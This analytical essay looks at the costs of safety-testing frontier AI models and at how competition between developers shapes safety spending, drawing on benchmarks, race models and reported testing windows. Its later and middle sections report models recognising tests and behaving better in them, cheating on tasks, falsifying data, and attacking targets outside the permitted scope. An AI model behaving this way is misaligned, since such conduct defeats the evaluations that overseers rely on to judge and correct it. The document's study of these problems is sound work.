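More tokens don't improve results on every test. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. AISI is trying to work out how large a budget each kind of test needs, and whether cheap runs can predict the results of expensive ones.

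Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues that longer tasks explain the rise in running costs. It estimates that frontier models complete tasks near the limit of their ability at about 3% of the cost of a person, and that this percentage has not increased as models have improved. For a 16-hour task at $100 an hour, a human expert would cost $1,600 and the model about $48. If this pattern holds, paying for human baselines will remain a bigger problem than paying for the model's attempts. METR had already cut back on baselines by January 2026, when only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times and the rest relied on estimates.

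Developers pay for these runs again with each version of a model. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a long software benchmark can cost more than $2,200 and that developing an agent may take dozens of passes. Thirty passes at that price would cost $66,000. Each pass covers one configuration, so testing several snapshots, effort settings or sets of safeguards multiplies the cost.

A new version can also cost more to test than the last. The Decoder reports that a full run of the Intelligence Index, a collection of evaluations from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for the earlier Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its prices, because the newer model wrote about 1.7 times as much. But GPT-6.2 Astra cost 61% less than GPT-6 Astra on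 Zero Energy.

### Replacing tests that models have beaten

Replacing saturated tests probably costs more than extra runs. METR's task set, for example, has needed a lot of upkeep. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated. By May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that the set could not reliably measure models beyond 16 hours.

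AISI had a similar problem. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the institute then built a series of harder ranges and expected that no model released in 2026 would complete one of them, Zero Energy. A model completed it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian.

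AISI can still get some use out of the range. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI plans to test other companies' models on it, and the two Astra models still differ in time and cost even though both always win. But AISI can no longer use Zero Energy to show that a model as strong as Astra can't break into a hardened network. At the assumed construction cost of $300,000, a range costs $30,000 per model if it serves ten models and $150,000 if it serves two.

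### What automated testers make cheaper

AI models can do much of the routine work of testing, such as writing attack prompts, simulating users and grading results. The savings are largest in reading logs. The logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard contain 2.5 billion tokens, which would take one person about 60 years to read full-time. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to inspect the logs from four of the nine benchmarks. They found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and using the wrong credit card to book flights. They also found that one scaffold had leaked answers to the agents, which invalidated results that had already cost a significant amount to produce.

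Good software saves staff time as well. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week until Kapoor and colleagues built a common system that cut this to hours. *EarlyEval* uses a program that predicts from an agent's first steps whether the agent will succeed, and stops the run once the prediction is confident enough. On three benchmarks, this cut token use substantially while preserving the agents' rankings. This method suits safety tests less well, because an agent may misbehave only near the end of a long task.

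People still have to decide which harms to test for, whether a task resembles the real danger and how serious a strange result is. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which the tested model may have cheated, but several human reviewers then check those runs.

Using an AI grader to test a model also requires testing the grader. Suppose the grader reads 30,000 transcripts and flags none. This supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 only if the grader would have flagged the failures. Experts could check by reading 300 of the transcripts at random. If they found no failures, the rule of three would show only that fewer than about 1% of the transcripts contain a failure the grader missed, a bound 100 times too weak to support the 1 in 10,000 figure.

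Planting known failures works better. If the grader catches all of 300 planted examples, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such failures, and the original bound of 1 in 10,000 barely changes. If each example takes an expert an hour at $100 an hour, the check costs $30,000. Its reliability still depends on how closely the examples resemble failures that nobody has seen yet.

METR has run a similar experiment, in which agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned one and a monitor model tried to spot it. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent, so a developer would be wise to repeat the check whenever either model changes.

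### When models recognise tests

The rule of three also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. METR reports that models typically recognise tests and behave better in them. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Clean runs provide less evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises a fraction *q* of them and always behaves well in those. Only (1 − *q*)*n* of the runs then provide any information, and the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/((1 − *q*)*n*). If the model recognises 90% of tests, 30,000 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 3,000 unrecognised ones. The $5 million of testing that seemed to rule out failure rates above 1 in 10,000 now rules out only rates above 1 in 1,000, and each informative run costs $1,680 instead of $168. If the model recognises every test, the runs provide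 no information, however many there are.

Testers also don't know *q*. They can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning or internal activity, and METR is exploring this, but a model may recognise a test without leaving a readable sign. METR is also considering highly realistic simulations but doesn't yet know whether they are feasible. They would probably cost more to build than ordinary tests, and developers would have to keep updating them as models learned to spot the differences.

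A model that recognises a test of its abilities may deliberately do badly, but recognising the test does not weaken the evidence if it succeeds. The Astra models broke into Zero Energy, whether or not they knew it was a simulation.

### The shortest possible testing window

Testers can pay to speed up some of this work by running thousands of attempts at once. Adding attempts then mostly raises the bill, but testing still takes at least as long as a single attempt. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to cut evaluations from weeks to hours. The 30,000 Zero Energy runs would take about 53 years one after another but about 19 days on 1,000 copies of the range. With unlimited copies, they would still take at least 15 hours, and nearly two days for a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra.

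Other steps have to happen in order. METR describes its own sequence:

1. Staff set up access to the model and fix technical problems.
2. They try the model on a small set of tasks and choose a scaffold that brings out its abilities.
3. They launch about 1,000 runs on the main tasks.
4. They check whether the model cheated or ran out of tokens, and human reviewers decide the doubtful cases.

In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because software breaks and tasks need repairs. Doubling the number of machines would therefore save about half a day. More reviewers might save several days, if METR could find and train them beforehand.

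Evaluators can do some of the slowest work months before the model arrives, such as building ranges, collecting human baselines and recruiting participants for a misuse study. But the participants can't start until the developer has a model close to the final one. If each person works for two days and the laboratory has room for only 20 people at a time, a study with 80 people using the model and 80 working without it takes eight sessions, or just over three working weeks.

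A careful automated evaluation of a new frontier model therefore seems to take at least one to two weeks, and a study with human participants at least a month. Both estimates assume that the tests find nothing serious. If reviewers find a dangerous flaw, the developer has to change the model or its safeguards and repeat at least some of the tests. Each repeat adds at least the length of the longest run plus the time people need to read the results.

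## Why would competition lower spending on safety?

A developer pays for its own safety testing, but much of the benefit goes to other people, and a rival may win its customers while the tests run. Economists and AI researchers have built several models of this situation, and in most of them competing companies take more risk than they would have agreed on together. But competition can make companies spend more on safety when customers notice the errors.

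### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to test a new model properly or skip testing. The table shows their profits in arbitrary units.

| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10 each | A gets 4, B gets 13 |
| A skips testing | A gets 13, B gets 4 | 6 each |

If B tests, A earns 10 by testing and 13 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 4 by testing and 6 by skipping. Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when both companies are careful and understand the danger. Promising to test doesn't help much, because each company gains 3 by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own.

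Now suppose customers leave a company whose untested model fails, so that a company that skips testing while the other tests earns 9 instead of 13. If B tests, A earns 10 by testing and 9 by skipping, so the outcome where both test is now stable. The outcome where both skip is also stable, because a company that tests alone still earns 4 instead of 6. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, A expects to earn 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) by testing and 9*p* + 6(1 − *p*) by skipping, so testing is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds.

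Some of the customers who leave might also go to the careful company. If that raised its profit from 4 to more than 6, testing would be more profitable than skipping it even when the rival skips, so both companies would test.

The drop from 13 to 9 depends on customers noticing the failure and blaming the right company. A travel agency's customers will notice if its chatbot invents a refund rule. But if a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, and most of them have never bought anything from the developer. The developer's customers got the service they paid for and have little reason to leave. This kind of harm is an externality, meaning it falls on someone other than the company that made the decision.

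Lawsuits and fines could punish a company when customers don't, but they probably wouldn't make it pay for all the harm it causes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) assumes that a firm pays for only part of the harm from a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects fiercely competing companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, but argues that they neglect catastrophic risks.

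### Number of teams, skill and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is a simple mathematical model of the argument about catastrophic risks. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

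When *e* is 1, each team values only its own victory, so the runner-up would rather win with almost no safety than lose. If all the teams know each other's skill, the leader stays ahead by choosing a safety level no higher than its lead in skill. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses *s* = 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5, the runner-up has less to gain from overtaking, and the same leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 and stay ahead.

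Working through the model with *e* = 1 gives the following probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Maximum skill | Teams know no one's skill, even their own | Teams know only their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More teams make disaster more likely because the runner-up is usually closer to the leader. Larger differences in skill make it less likely because a team with a big lead can give up some speed and still win. A team that doesn't know where it stands gives up a moderate amount of safety, but one that knows a rival is right behind it gives up nearly all safety. In this model, publishing how capable each team's system is would therefore make the race more dangerous.

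That conclusion depends heavily on the teams choosing only once, so they can't see a rival slow down and then do the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that such a static model leaves out observation and coordination over time. When companies can respond to each other, as in their models, transparency generally helps.

### Gan's racing hurdle

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate how much faster companies develop AI when they compete. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys the future profits of all of them.

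Slowing down has a benefit and a cost in this model. Safety research has more time to produce knowledge before each new level of capability, but the world also spends longer with dangerous systems. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month". A value of 1% means that an extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01. A company accepts another month only if this value reaches a minimum, which Gan calls its hurdle. For a racing company, the hurdle is

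*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

The symbols have these meanings and values:

- *N* is the number of companies, which is 3.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. It measures how much a company loses simply because its profits arrive a month later.
- *κ* measures how much a head start helps in winning the market, and is 0.075 per month. A one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.
- *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, which Gan sets at one half. The companies split the rest equally.

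The first term, *Nr*, comes to 0.75%. A company that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that three companies would remove together, but it bears the full loss from its own delay, so the benefit has to be three times as large before slowing down alone is worthwhile.

The second term, *κ(N − 1)π*, is 7.5%. A company that delays by a month becomes less likely to win the prize, which either of its two rivals could take instead. The two terms add up to about 8.3% a month.

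Under a common rule, every company cuts its research share equally, so their relative positions don't change. The companies together also count the whole reduction in hazard, so the hurdle is *r*, or 0.25%, which is 1/33 of the racing hurdle.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
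| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The first three rows of results assume that every company spends 5% of its compute on safety research. Gan also tried forcing every company to spend 25%. The racing companies then raised capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 53.6%. The companies undo part of the benefit by going faster, because a safer world makes each month of delay less valuable. When Gan instead made safety research more productive, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the gain.

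In the 25% case, safety takes 25% of compute and capability research takes the other 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. The companies in Gan's model can do this because revenue from customers during the takeoff doesn't count towards their payoff. A real company that needs to pay for its chips couldn't shut down its product, so it would probably offset less of the requirement than the companies in the model do.

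A single company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction all three would achieve together. A voluntary agreement to slow down wouldn't last, since each company would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects the race to stay as fast under the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed.

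### Which of Gan's results depend on the inputs

These numbers describe a scenario and don't measure any real company. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research. Gan then chose *κ* so that the companies in the model would also put in half, and calculated the 69 months from these inputs.

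The 8.3% is also less informative than it looks. If companies really race that hard while each month of delay is worth 8.3%, the prize must be driving them, since it is the only factor in this model besides discounting and shared hazard. But nobody has measured how much a head start is worth in this market. If *κ* were half as large, the companies would put 8% of their compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. Halving the winner's share of the industry's value instead would have almost the same effect.

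Lowering the probability of catastrophe from a full-speed takeoff to 25% reduces the racing hurdle from 8.3% to 1.7% a month and shrinks the gap between racing and a common rule from 69 percentage points to 21. The share of that gap explained by the prize also falls, from 65% to 44%. Gan calculated these shares by removing the prize and the shared-hazard problem in both possible orders and averaging the results.

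The calibration fails if the full-speed probability is below about 11.8% or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of *κ* then makes the companies choose 50%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median probabilities of 5–10%, which would be below the 11.8% limit. But those surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff, so the probability conditional on one should be higher.

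The most important assumption is that safety research works. If it produced no useful knowledge, waiting would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. If it does work, the direction of the result seems fairly robust. In the cases Gan reports where the fit succeeds, racing companies go faster than they would under a common rule. The figure of 69 months is much less certain, and a research share of 0.06% would be an almost complete stop, which no company has proposed.

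Gan's model also provides little evidence about safety budgets, because it treats safety spending as fixed. Gan notes that if companies could choose, they would move compute from serving customers to safety, since serving customers earns them nothing in the model. The model is better evidence about haste, which still matters for testing because evaluators need calendar time.

### Where the race models disagree

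*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that choose between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company has limited resources, so anything it spends on speed is unavailable for safety. When the same total resources are divided among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the danger rises.

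Gan's result on the number of companies sounds similar but comes from a different experiment, in which each additional company brings its own compute and the industry-wide hazard at any given research share stays the same. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, individual companies may slow down as more enter, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which had one to five companies.

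By contrast, an earlier paper by one of the three economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), finds that additional competitors make everyone less reckless, and that the main danger comes from having at least two. In its model, players compete through an unsafe activity that kills them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Together, these papers suggest that going from one developer to two probably increases the risk, but they give much less reason to think that going from five to six does.

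Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of companies above which every company races even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Giving each company more resources makes AGI safer when there are fewer companies than the critical number, because they use some of the resources for safety, but more dangerous when there are more. A limit on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few developers.

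*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and the loser is doomed, so a player prefers even a slim chance of winning and surviving to losing. The size of the catastrophe then has no effect on the decision to race. Warning companies that the danger is greater than they thought would not slow them down, although well-designed liability would still discourage unsafe deployment.

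*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, reaches a different conclusion. In its model, two companies decide when to stop developing AI, and stopping is permanent. If the danger is low compared with the profits from further progress, each company continues whatever its rival does. If the danger is high, each prefers to stop if its rival does too. When both can see each other's decisions immediately, they always stop eventually, because a company that stops knows its rival will see this and follow.

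This outcome can fail if a company takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, because racing until disaster then becomes an equilibrium (a stable pattern in which neither company gains by changing its own strategy). If companies learn this faster, both eventually stop, but each still waits for the other to go first, so the technology advances somewhat too far. If each company thinks it likely enough that its rival is the type that never stops, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.

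Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let companies slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge improves at a constant rate *g*, measured against a maximum development speed of 1. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find three ranges:

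| Effective hazard | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Keeping pace with safety knowledge forever is not stable, and racing is |
| Between the two limits | Racing and keeping pace are both stable |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Keeping pace is stable, and always racing is not |

In one example, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two companies that start level each earn about 16% more if both keep pace with safety than if both race. But a company with a small lead would lose about 1.5% if it slowed down until a rival that always races caught up. This is much like the two-company game with customers who punish failures, where it was stable for both companies to test and also for both to skip testing.

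Companies find it harder to keep pace with a rival whose progress is hidden. If others see a company's new capabilities only after a delay, the company can use that time to build a lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Information helps in this case because companies can use it to punish a rival that tries to pull ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model implies the opposite, because its teams can use what they learn only to cut safety.

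The models also differ on how competitors respond when one company slows down. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that one company's credible commitment to slow down should lead its competitors to do the same. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the ratio of the prize to what each company keeps anyway. With three companies, rivals slow down if the ratio is above 3 and speed up if it is below 3. Gan's baseline ratio is exactly 3, so the direction of the response to small changes is uncertain.

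The disagreement comes partly from timing. In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so it can't reward a rival's restraint or punish a rival for breaking an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can do both, which seems closer to how real developers behave. But their model covers only two companies and assumes that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate regardless of how much the companies spend on it. None of these models has been fitted to data on real safety budgets.

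Choi and colleagues come closest to addressing whether a company cuts its testing short. They analyze two companies that choose between releasing now and running a beta test first, where whoever releases first gets a larger share of the market. Both companies may release too early, especially if the first-mover advantage is large. This is more likely when their technology is similar, because if one company's model is safe, the other's probably is too, and being first matters most when both products survive.

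Competition can also delay releases, even in a theoretical model designed to study premature ones. If beta tests are unreliable and the two companies' AI models are alike, a company can learn more by watching its rival's release than by testing its own model. Each may then wait for the other to take the risk, and fewer companies release early than would maximise their joint profits.

### When competition raises safety spending

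Tsoy makes the clearest case for the opposite effect. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model, and several deployers use it in competing products. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety and negotiates fees with the deployers. The deployers then add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents cost the deployers money through damaged reputations or fines, so a safer product is cheaper to supply.

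Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A deployer that reduces its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. It counts the sales it takes from rivals as a gain, although they are only a transfer within the industry.

Tsoy's profit formula illustrates this. Suppose two deployers each have a unit cost equal to half the highest price any customer would pay, and one then cuts its cost by a tenth through safety training.

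| | Very different products (similarity 0.2) | Close substitutes (similarity 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of the deployer that invests alone | +23% | +36% |
| Profit of its rival | −2% | −13% |
| Profit of each if both invest | +21% | +21% |

These figures leave out the cost of the training. With close substitutes, a deployer that invests alone raises its profit by 36%, but each gains only 21% when both invest. If the training costs 25% of a deployer's original profit, each would pay for it when its rival does not, but both would be worse off if both paid than if neither did. This dilemma has the same logic as the two-company game, but it pushes both companies towards more safety.

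The provider has weaker incentives because its safety training helps every deployer, but it receives only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. If it can recover half of what the deployers save, it will stop investing once another dollar of training saves them less than two dollars, even though any saving above one dollar would justify the expense. Tsoy therefore concludes that the provider may invest too little, which matters because deployers can't do most of the provider's work themselves.

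Tsoy also examines rules that impose a minimum safety level on the provider or on the deployers. Both kinds increase safety investment, but strict rules also reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule could reduce safety investment. Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competing deployers or detailed bargaining.

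These results are consistent with the race models, because Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and looks mainly at competition between deployers, not between frontier developers. They suggest that competition will affect different parts of a safety budget differently. A company has a commercial reason to pay for tests that catch invented refund rules, toxic replies or an agent that deletes a customer's files. It has much less reason to pay for a study of whether its model helps someone build a biological weapon, since its customers would rarely notice whether it had done the study.

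Training an agent to respect restrictions helps protect both customers and outsiders. Companies under competitive pressure are least likely to pay for work that protects only outsiders, such as dangerous-capability evaluations that don't help sell the product.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

All of these models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds.

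The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players shared the prize. Players also earned a small amount each round, and they earned more if they chose Unsafe. But every Unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner or tied player would lose everything. A player who always chose Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of this loss, depending on the group.

Even in the 90% group, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player could win by choosing Unsafe once. That choice created a 10% risk of losing everything but raised the player's expected payoff from 59 units to about 99. If both players always chose Unsafe, each could expect only about 7 units.

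The main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often in the 60% and 90% groups, and their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices.

The positive findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran afterwards. The strongest predictor was the opponent's last move. In the fullest regressions, if the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by 1.8 to 1.9. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

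Participants who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind instead of level raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. This estimate was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (*p* = 0.11). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly reversed. The evidence that people copy an unsafe rival is therefore stronger than the evidence that falling behind makes them take risks.

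Neither finding establishes a cause, because each player's position and latest move depend on what happened earlier in the race, and a player who is behind may differ from a leader in other ways. The participants were also individuals playing a short online game, and 44% of them were from South Africa. Companies have boards, lawyers and safety staff who might restrain them or push them further.

In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. People might well take more risks when others bear part of the loss, but the experiment didn't test this. Every participant also had a rival and the same prize to compete for. Without a comparison group that developed the technology alone, the results can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused.

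## Has competition shortened testing in practice?

Outside testers have sometimes had a week or less with a new frontier model, and people who worked at OpenAI blame the short testing times on the rush to keep up with rivals. But recorded testing times have not fallen steadily, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models they could have sold. Nearly all the evidence with specific dates concerns OpenAI, perhaps only because more of its testers have talked to reporters or published reports.

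### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. OpenAI was about to release o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with the six months allowed for GPT-4 in 2023.

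The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises other complaints from the same people. They said OpenAI had promised special tests for misuse, such as building biological weapons, but had run them only on older, weaker models. These tests require custom data, extra training of the model and outside experts. They also said OpenAI had given testers checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, and then developed them further. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

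OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In The Decoder's account, OpenAI gave no alternative figure for the number of days.

All three articles relay one newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence. Eight people is a good number of sources for a leak like this, though they may have seen different models or different parts of the process. The comparison with GPT-4 is also imprecise. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training, but that period included changing the model as well as testing it. Comparing testing time alone would show a smaller gap, though probably still a large one.

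Unnamed employees had made a similar claim about GPT-4o in 2024, saying that OpenAI squeezed its tests for dangerous capabilities into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o describes red-teaming in several phases, including one in which 65 people tried final candidates for the model. Both accounts could be true, because a company can run a long red-teaming programme and still rush the tests that decide whether it may release the model.

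### What evaluators have put on record

External evaluators who publish under their own names give firmer dates. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. It had access to GPT-5 four weeks before that model's release in August. METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without the usual safeguards, with access to the model's raw reasoning, but did not state how many days it had.

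| Model | Reported window | Source of the figure | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | Press reports; OpenAI gave a similar figure | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | Unnamed staff | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | One week | External evaluator | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | Days | Unnamed staff and testers | Checkpoints, "nearly identical" according to OpenAI |
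| GPT-5, August 2025 | Four weeks | External evaluator | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not stated | External evaluator | Final checkpoint |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Three days | OpenAI's system card | Near-final version |

These rows measure different things. The six months for GPT-4 include OpenAI's own safety work, while the three days for Astra are the time one outside organisation had with the model. OpenAI's staff had much longer with Astra, since the company restricted work on it on 7 August, nearly four weeks before the release.

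The two dated METR testing windows come closest to a fair comparison, because both involve the same evaluator and the same developer. The window grew from one week to four while competition between developers was hardly easing. Two data points can't establish a trend, but they contradict the idea that every new model gets less testing time than the last.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with Astra, well below the one to two weeks that METR needs for a standard measurement. According to OpenAI's card, Apollo could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the highest, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.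 Apollo concluded that, with so much test awareness and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model being well aligned.

AISI also ran short of time with Astra. It could not complete its tests of whether the model could evade monitoring while working as an agent, and it said limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. In separate simulated hacking exercises, the institute found that Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. According to the card, OpenAI released Astra while follow-up experiments were still under way to test whether the model did this only because it had spotted the simulation.

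Testing can be limited by things other than time. After GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI had found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not test the final set-up properly. Transformer doesn't give the reason, which could have been a technical fault.

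METR's main difficulty in testing GPT-5.6 Sol was that the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks about 11 hours long half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks more than 270 hours long if it counted as success. More time might have let METR repair some of the tasks, but it wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating. METR also argued that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

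Evaluators' accounts are not fully independent either. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on confidential information.

### Safety reports that came late

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card in August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card in April. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. In each case, customers could use the model for weeks before they could read the developer's account of its risks.

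More recent OpenAI system cards have come out on time. Astra's came out on release day, and so did OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, the launch date given in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Some gaps remain, though. For example, the GPT-5.4 Thinking card doesn't cover the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro.

A late report is weak evidence of short testing. The developer may have finished the tests on time and been slow to write them up, or it may have released the model while some tests were still running. Even a report published on launch day can leave out important tests. The Decoder notes that o3-mini's report gave a result for the older GPT-4o after extra training on a biological task, but no equivalent result for newer models. Still, a late report stops outsiders from objecting before the release, when an objection might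 do the most good.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's system cards until he resigned in October 2026. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks it needs, Mint reports. Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, made a similar complaint when he resigned in 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

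Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he compared AI development with nuclear engineering and aviation, which rely on redundancy so that no single fault causes a disaster. He argued that AI developers have far less redundancy, even though an irreversible loss of control over AI would do more harm than any one meltdown. He wants companies to draw on experts from such fields. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds systems much more capable than today's.

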